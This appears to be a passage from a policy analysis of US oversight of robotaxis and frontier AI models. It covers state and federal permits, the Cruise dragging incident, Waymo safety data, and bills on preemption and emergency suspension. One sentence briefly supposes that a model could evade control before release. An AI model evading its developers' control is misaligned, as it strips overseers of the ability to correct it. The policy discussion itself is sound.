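A vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals may not meet existing federal standards, in which case its maker needs an exemption. An exemption normally lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained one in the summer of 2026, according to Techdirt. Zoox would also need state permits to charge for rides in California, so this is the closest that driverless cars come to needing both state and federal approval. But the exemption concerns the standards that the vehicle can't meet, so it isn't a good test of how well the vehicle drives.

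NHTSA is also investigating whether Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin break the federal standards. Ann Carlson, who once ran NHTSA, told reporters that the investigation probably showed the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". Even this limited form of federal approval depends on the maker asking for it.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. A recall of a driverless fleet usually means a software update, and it applies in every state. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes federal work on new requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road.

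### California's two agencies

California requires driverless car companies to get approval from its Department of Motor Vehicles before operating on public roads. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

California's DMV tightened its process in April 2026. Under the new rules, described in the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. Cars must cover 50,000 miles in each testing stage, and heavy trucks 500,000. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

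The mileage minimum can catch only very bad systems. An early Waymo study estimated that human drivers in the company's service areas had about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles. A driverless car with ten times that rate would still have about a 25% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The DMV therefore has to rely heavily on the safety case, which the company writes.

The California Public Utilities Commission reviews different risks from the DMV. It requires a passenger safety plan that covers, among other things, how riders find the right car, how they reach a human for help and what happens if someone threatens them. To expand its service, a company needs approval from the DMV first and then from the commission. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates for Waymo, which show how long a second review can take.

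| Waymo's request | DMV approved | Waymo filed with the commission | Commission approved | Days from filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless fares, around San Francisco | Before filing | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| San José and nearby areas | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
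| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

In the latest review, commission staff took three months to ask Waymo for more information about children riding alone and about major disruptions. Waymo replied in two weeks, and staff approved the request three months after that. The questions were useful, but collecting the answers accounted for little of the delay.

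San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys, as Waymos had blocked streets during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted local governments to have a say. Commission staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that local control was a matter for the commission's general rulemaking. The transit agency knew the trolley network better than the DMV or the commission did, but it had no way to use that knowledge in the commission's review.

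The April rules give local officials some power after launch. During an emergency they can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave. Since July 2026 police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond (Covington (2026)). The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operating weather without suspending the whole service.

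### Texas, Arizona and the easier states

From 2017, Texas let driverless cars operate without a state permit and barred cities from regulating them. Under a 2025 law, companies have needed authorization from the Texas DMV since late May 2026 to run a commercial service with no driver. A company states, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, carry a recording device and meet federal standards, and it supplies a plan for police and firefighters. Texas doesn't require staged testing, as California does. The main benefit of the new system is that officials can restrict or withdraw a company's authorization if its cars endanger the public.

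In autumn 2025 the Austin school district reported about 20 cases of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses. The district asked the company to stay off the roads when pupils were travelling, and Waymo refused. That December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to fix their software, but the district reported further violations afterwards. Bus cameras had revealed a fault that neither the state nor the federal government caught before launch, and Texas had no permit at the time that it could suspend.

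Arizona also relies mainly on companies' own statements. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a California permit. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed them. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later.

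Uber's move from California to Arizona was forum shopping by a developer of autonomous AI, and it happened without any reciprocity between states. Arizona accepted a company that had just refused to follow another state's rules, and Arizona residents bore the risk. A California permit might not have prevented the death, since the permit Uber refused was for testing with a human in the car.

Illinois legislators may revisit a bill to test driverless vehicles and study how they could fit into public transport (Malevska, 2026, *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated*). States are also writing rules for driverless trucks, whose deployment has met public opposition and lawsuits (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

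### The Cruise crash

California had approved Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, in stages. TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE* describes Cruise's first driverless passenger permit, which allowed 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10pm and 6am, at up to 30 mph and in reasonable weather. On 10 August 2023 the commission let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet during the investigation.

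On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a San Francisco street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her before stopping. The car's software misread this as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

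Cruise staff met regulators the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video in meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told officials about the dragging, which many Cruise employees already knew about.

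| Regulator | What it lacked at first | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | The footage of the dragging, until 13 October | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | The full video, until 19 October | Suspended the passenger permit on 24 October, and later settled for $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Any mention of the dragging in Cruise's first written reports | Opened an investigation in mid-October 2023, oversaw a recall that November, and fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 |

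NHTSA opened the first formal investigation, which examined how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. The DMV was the first to take the cars off the road, mainly on the grounds that they were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The commission's suspension followed automatically because its passenger permit depends on the DMV's permit.

California's suspension did not apply in Texas or Arizona, where Cruise also operated. Two days later the company voluntarily paused its driverless service everywhere. That November it recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following month, citing the cost and growing competition. By then it had spent about $10 billion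 on Cruise.

Federal approval before launch probably would not have prevented the injury if it had relied on mileage. Cruise's recall notice estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the more frequent rate, a 50,000-mile test would have had about a 0.5% chance of encountering one. A reviewer might have found the fault by asking what the car does after hitting someone, or by staging such a crash on a test track. In terms of the earlier probability model, a second reviewer would have had to look for a different fault, because more of the same driving would have revealed almost nothing.

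Having more than one regulator helped after the crash because the DMV learned from another agency what information it was missing. But this depended on officials talking to each other, since Cruise was the main source of information for all three agencies.

California's rules are clearer about how a permission ends than how it is restored. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, acknowledges that the commission's rules give a company no clear way to regain its passenger permit after the DMV reinstates it. Under the proposal, the company would have to document the reinstatement and show that it had resolved the cause of the suspension. Commission staff could then restore the permit or refer difficult cases to the commissioners. H.R. 238 would end a permission automatically but has no procedure for restoring it.

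### How safe the fleets are

Waymo has published the most evidence. A peer-reviewed 2025 study by its researchers covered 56.7 million miles driven up to January of that year with nobody in the driver's seat. The researchers compared Waymo's cars with human drivers on similar types of road in the same areas. They took the human figures from police records and adjusted them for unreported injury crashes.

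Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected from the human benchmark. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Small errors in adjusting the benchmark could not explain differences this large.

Company employees wrote that study, which is a reason for caution, but insurance records show a similar result. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers from the same places. They counted nine property damage claims, where 78 would be expected at the human rate, and two bodily injury claims, where 26 would be expected. Claims measure something slightly different from crashes, because they depend on who was at fault.

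Neither study settles whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths, because at the US rate of about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have had fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. That is fair for comparing robotaxis with the driving they replace, but it makes them look better than a comparison with a sober driver in a new car would.

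Waymo's results can't be generalized to other companies. Cruise operated on the same city's streets with the same kinds of permit, but its software had a dangerous fault. A regulator has to distinguish between such companies before the difference shows up in crash figures.

The figures also don't show whether permits make roads safer. Waymo operates in California, which has staged permits, and in Arizona, which has no comparable review, but it doesn't write different driving software for each state. Any precautions it takes because of California's process probably benefit passengers in Phoenix too. Street layouts, weather and speeds also differ between states. To isolate the effect of permits, researchers would need several companies in states with staged permits and several in states without them, along with crash reports collected in the same way and adjusted for where the cars drove.

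If human drivers have 2.8 injury crashes per million miles and driverless cars avoid most of them, each million driverless miles that review postpones results in roughly two additional injury crashes, provided those trips would have replaced human-driven ones. This is a serious argument against a slow second approval for a company with Waymo's record, but it hardly applies to a new entrant with no record.

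### The bills in Congress

The main federal proposal is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390). The February text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), would require a manufacturer to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system. The manufacturer would give the safety case to federal officials on request, but no official would have to approve it before launch.

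A state could not prohibit a manufacturer with a safety case from selling its driving system or introducing it into interstate commerce. Under the text, states could still make rules on traffic, registration, insurance, congestion and how vehicles operate, if those rules are "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system.

The effect on California's permits is uncertain. The DMV could argue that its permit governs driving on public roads, not sale. But the DMV judges whether the software drives safely, which plainly relates to performance, so a company would have a good argument for preemption. The commission's passenger plan looks less likely to be preempted, because most of it concerns how the company treats its riders. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley, reads the January draft as barring states from regulating vehicles with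 a safety case on file but possibly allowing rules for vehicles already in use.

The bill would also stop states from setting their own crash reporting requirements, unless they were identical to the federal ones. Manufacturers would report to a national database within 30 days of a crash, or within ten days of learning of it if that was later. State agencies would get access, subject to confidentiality rules. After the Cruise crash, the DMV had the full video on day 11 and suspended the company on day 22. Under the bill, Cruise's report would not have been due until day 30.

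On the other hand, the bill keeps injured people's right to sue under state law even when a company has complied. Patients harmed by devices with premarket approval mostly lost that right in *Riegel*.

Industry groups want one national rule. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blames missing federal standards and conflicting state laws for slow adoption (Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) supports the bill for similar reasons. A company that must satisfy different reviewers in each state faces repeated costs. However, Waymo's California dates suggest that slow staff work can matter as much as conflicting rules.

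Safety groups object to what would replace the state checks. Brooks (2026), who heads the Center for Auto Safety, told the House subcommittee that the draft removed accountability to state and local governments and left out vital protections. He also criticized the lack of a requirement to submit safety cases routinely. Unions also oppose the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Some Democrats want more data on cars that stop unexpectedly and obstruct emergency crews. San Francisco has taken its complaints to Washington after the power cut and the 4 July traffic jams (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

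The critics have the stronger argument as the bill stands. H.R. 7390 would weaken the state's power to refuse without giving NHTSA a decision to make before launch, so for some companies no agency could block a launch in advance. A national rule could sensibly replace fifty technical reviews if a federal agency carried out one good review.

The 2026 bill's prospects are poor for now. A 2017 bill with the same name passed the House unanimously, but its Senate counterpart never reached a floor vote, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The 2026 bill passed its House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February, after its Democratic co-author, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support. FutureSearch (2026), a site that publishes machine-written forecasts, found no further action on the bill by late November. The bill will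 lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

Driverless trucks have a better chance of getting a federal framework. In May, a House committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring makers to show that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). The bill would also confirm that existing federal preemption of state truck-safety laws covers automated trucks. Jacobin's *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026) attributes that provision to months of industry lobbying.

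After the Democrats won the House in November, campaigners asked them to abandon the bill. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee, replied that there was no time to start from scratch (Wilson 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). His committee's version would prevent states from setting their own safety rules for interstate trucks while the department was still writing the federal standard.

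## Frontier models and the contest over who may block them

The truck bill would at least give a federal department the job of writing a standard. No agency has that job for general-purpose AI models, which can write software, draft a contract or answer a patient's questions. A company can release one without state or federal permission. Three states make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and federal officials may examine a model before release if its developer agrees. Since 2025 Congress has argued mainly about whether to stop the states from doing more. In 2026 members of both chambers also began work on bills that would let the federal government block a model.

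### State laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. The laws concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An ordinary prescribing error by Tern, the hypothetical blood-pressure prescriber, would be far too small to qualify as a catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the three laws with a federal draft.

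| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
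| Permission needed before release | No | No | No |

The New York dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois dates come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

In its framework, a developer explains which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them and how it decides whether to release a model. It must also publish a report on each new model before or when it releases the model. Nobody in government has to read either document before the release. A state can punish a developer for breaking its framework, but the developer sets the standards in it.

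In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Even that bill would have left the first judgement of risk to the developer and let the state sue afterwards.

The small fines limit what disclosure can achieve. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading laboratories. The 10²⁶-operation training threshold is another weak point. Models trained below it are exempt however capable they are, and developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing.

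### A federal review that developers can decline

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that sets up classified benchmarks, run by the National Security Agency, to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A developer whose model scores above a threshold may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a note by the law firm Taft. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Trump had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

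The review gives officials information they would not otherwise have, and the federal government can run classified tests better than any state can. But an official who finds a serious danger during the 30 days can only ask the developer to fix it, and a careless developer can skip the review. The threshold also depends on cyber capability, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might not qualify.

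Some lawyers expect the scheme to become harder to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications, and Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* notes that developers have incentives to take part. If the main laboratories all join, a company that stays out may have to explain why to government customers, insurers and, after an accident, a jury, though that pressure would not amount to a veto.

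### A ten-year ban and an executive order

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy. Senators tried a five-year compromise, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. A ban that broad would probably have blocked state licensing of AI clinicians as well as the state laws on frontier models.

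Trump took up the cause with an executive order in December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. According to Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department then intervened in a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against Colorado. The Colorado law concerns algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the case is about how people use AI rather than the release of frontier models.

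The order cannot displace Colorado's law by itself. The Constitution ranks itself, federal laws and treaties above state law, while an executive order instructs the president's own officials. An agency can displace state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject. The attorney general lost *Gonzales v. Oregon* because Congress had not given him that power. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law already conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

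Opponents of a state AI law would likely argue that it regulates business in other states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were outside California. A state law on AI models would not be invalid merely because developers elsewhere had to change their practices.

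### The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

The next attempt in Congress was narrower and bipartisan. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate the use of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to replace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois with similar federal duties. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year for three years.

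The draft had critics on both the left and the right. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned a floor for state rules into a federal ceiling. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, published polls in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed weakening their states' laws (Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*). The polls are poor evidence of what voters thought of the draft, because the question about Obernolte referred to "efforts to weaken" California's laws, which encourages a hostile answer.

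In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a rewritten version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the narrower preemption won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Auditing includes any "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" related to catastrophic risk that a state makes a condition of releasing a model. If the bill passed, a state could not create its half of a dual-approval rule for frontier models.

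The bill's preemption covers less than the draft's, but it lasts longer because it has no expiry date. It also appears to take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. California could therefore be unable to enforce SB 53 for months before the federal replacement applied.

The word "new" may prevent that gap. California could argue that SB 53 survives because its obligations are not new. But the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. A judge would have to choose between the plain meaning of "new" and the sponsors' stated purpose. A sentence keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin would avoid the dispute.

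States could still help enforce the rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Once the federal government sued over the same violation, the state could not start its own case, and any case already under way would pause. A federal government that preferred a lenient settlement could therefore keep a stricter state from pursuing its own case by suing first.

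### Emergency orders instead of permission

Neither version of the House bill requires approval before release. The FRONTIER Act instead lets the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A suspension can cover development, release, use inside the company or only particular uses.

The bill sets out the process in detail:

- The secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the order can come first.
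- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
- While the provisional order is in force, the secretary may issue a final order based on a written finding. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a fresh finding.
- The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C. Until then, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

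If a developer asked for a hearing on day 10 and the secretary used all 30 days, five days would remain to issue a final order. If the secretary missed the deadline, they could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. A state similarly loses its veto over a water permit if it acts too slowly, but here the federal government would lose its power to act.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The power is therefore much stronger than anything in the state laws, but officials must discover the danger before they can use it. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a federally licensed auditor, which would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers would have no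 such auditor. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from the draft's 15 days to 72 hours, the limit New York and Illinois had already chosen.

The bill also sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. The official in charge may raise it by regulation but not lower it, so if dangerous models came to need less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

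### The Senate draft and the new Congress

Senators have discussed going further. Reuters reported in September that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. The senators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the tests. Those two choices would determine whether the bill created an approval system or another emergency power to block models.

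None of these proposals has become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Like H.R. 238, all of them will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. His officials have wanted to restrain the states, while many Democrats object to preemption, so a deal would probably have to trade some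 preemption for stronger federal duties.

### A state veto over a model released everywhere

State approval makes sense for Tern because a bad prescription written in Ohio mostly harms a patient in Ohio, but the catastrophic risks of a frontier model cross state lines. Suppose Ohio refused to approve a new model because it was too good at hacking, and the developer blocked users in Ohio. Ohio's businesses would lose the model's benefits, but the state would gain little protection, because someone in Nevada could still use the model to attack a hospital in Cleveland.

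If the developer could not treat Ohio separately from the rest of the country, Ohio's decision would apply nationwide. If all 50 states held such a veto, hardly any safe model would pass them all at the first attempt, as with separate state approvals for AI prescribers. Once a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no state can recall them.

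The state where a developer trains its models can inspect the developer's offices and restrict how the company uses them internally, which matters because a model could evade control before its release. California therefore has more practical power over frontier models than Ohio does. But if California required a licence, a developer could move its work elsewhere, as Uber did with its self-driving cars.

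Disclosure rules suit a single state better than approval rules do. A company writes the framework it publishes for California once, and an official in Ohio or a researcher in London can read it too. If Illinois requires an audit, customers in every state can benefit from its findings. This helps explain why the federal draft could borrow so much from the state laws.

### Licensing the use instead of the model

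States could license particular uses of a model rather than the model itself. Ohio could decide whether Tern may prescribe blood-pressure drugs without assessing whether the model inside it could help to build a weapon. The task is narrow enough to test, the patients live in the state, and officials can suspend the service without affecting people who use the same model to write letters. Both versions of the House bill protect state rules on use, so either would probably allow this approach.

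The line between a model and its use is still hard to draw. Many state laws mix the two, as Future of Privacy Forum points out, and a rule that forces a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release looks more like a rule on development. Tern's maker might count as both a developer and a deployer if it adapted a general model for prescribing, because the FRONTIER Act treats any company that builds or trains a model as a developer unless it is "solely" a deployer. The areas the bill preempts include reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they are catastrophic. Tern's maker might cite that wording to resist Ohio's demand for reports of harmed patients. Ohio would have the better argument, since the demand concerns treatment and the bill preserves rules on deployment, but the drafters could easily make this clear in the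 text.

A federal emergency order could also affect Tern. Unless the order provides otherwise, it applies to any model made by modifying the suspended one, including by fine-tuning (further training on specialized data). If Tern used such a model, a suspension prompted by a cyberattack could stop its prescriptions in every state, even though neither the FDA nor Ohio had found anything wrong with Tern. The secretary could exempt medical uses but would first have to know about them. A register of licensed uses, kept by the states, would help the secretary identify them.

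Use licences also don't cover the advice people get from general chatbots rather than specialized products. A patient can ask a chatbot whether to double a dose, and no company has applied for a licence to give that advice. A state can sue, as Pennsylvania did, if the chatbot poses as a doctor, but a licence aimed at prescribers won't cover every conversation that affects a prescription.

### A federal ceiling, a federal floor or no approval

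Supporters of a ceiling have a strong case on catastrophic risk. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. A model's ability to design a pathogen is the same in every state, so 50 separate reviews would mostly repeat one another. The federal government also holds the classified information needed for the best review. This reasoning gives weaker support to a single federal certificate for clinical AI, like the one Bergman proposed, because an AI prescriber's safety depends on local patients and clinics.

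A federal ceiling on state laws makes federal mistakes harder to correct. When the 1976 device law displaced California's, it at least gave the FDA a review to carry out. Like the driverless car bill, a ceiling on state model laws that came with only a federal disclosure requirement would take away the states' power to block deployment without creating a federal one.

A federal floor, which states could exceed, would keep the states as a backstop. They have legislated faster than Congress, and the federal bill now uses the 72-hour deadline that two of them set. The extra cost to companies is modest while the state laws require similar documents, but it would rise sharply if a state added an approval requirement, since the strictest state could then delay a national release. A federal floor for disclosure, with a ban on states adding their own approval requirements for the model itself, would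 keep most of the benefit of state experiments, and states could still license uses.

The first argument against any approval regime is that no reviewer has a proven way to tell which models would cause a catastrophe. Delay also withholds useful models from everyone, including people who defend computer systems. At the error rates assumed earlier for a single reviewer, and with one model in 100 dangerous, approval does more good than harm only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 12 times the harm of blocking a safe one. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the threshold rises to about 125 times. A catastrophe could easily exceed both thresholds, but blocking a leading model for months could also do great harm, and nobody has good estimates of either.

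Opponents of approval can also point out that an administration could abuse the power to block models, which would give it control over companies and the information people get from their products. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently took this concern seriously, because their bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised bans, but officials would have no power under the bill to delay a release over a danger they considered serious but not yet imminent.
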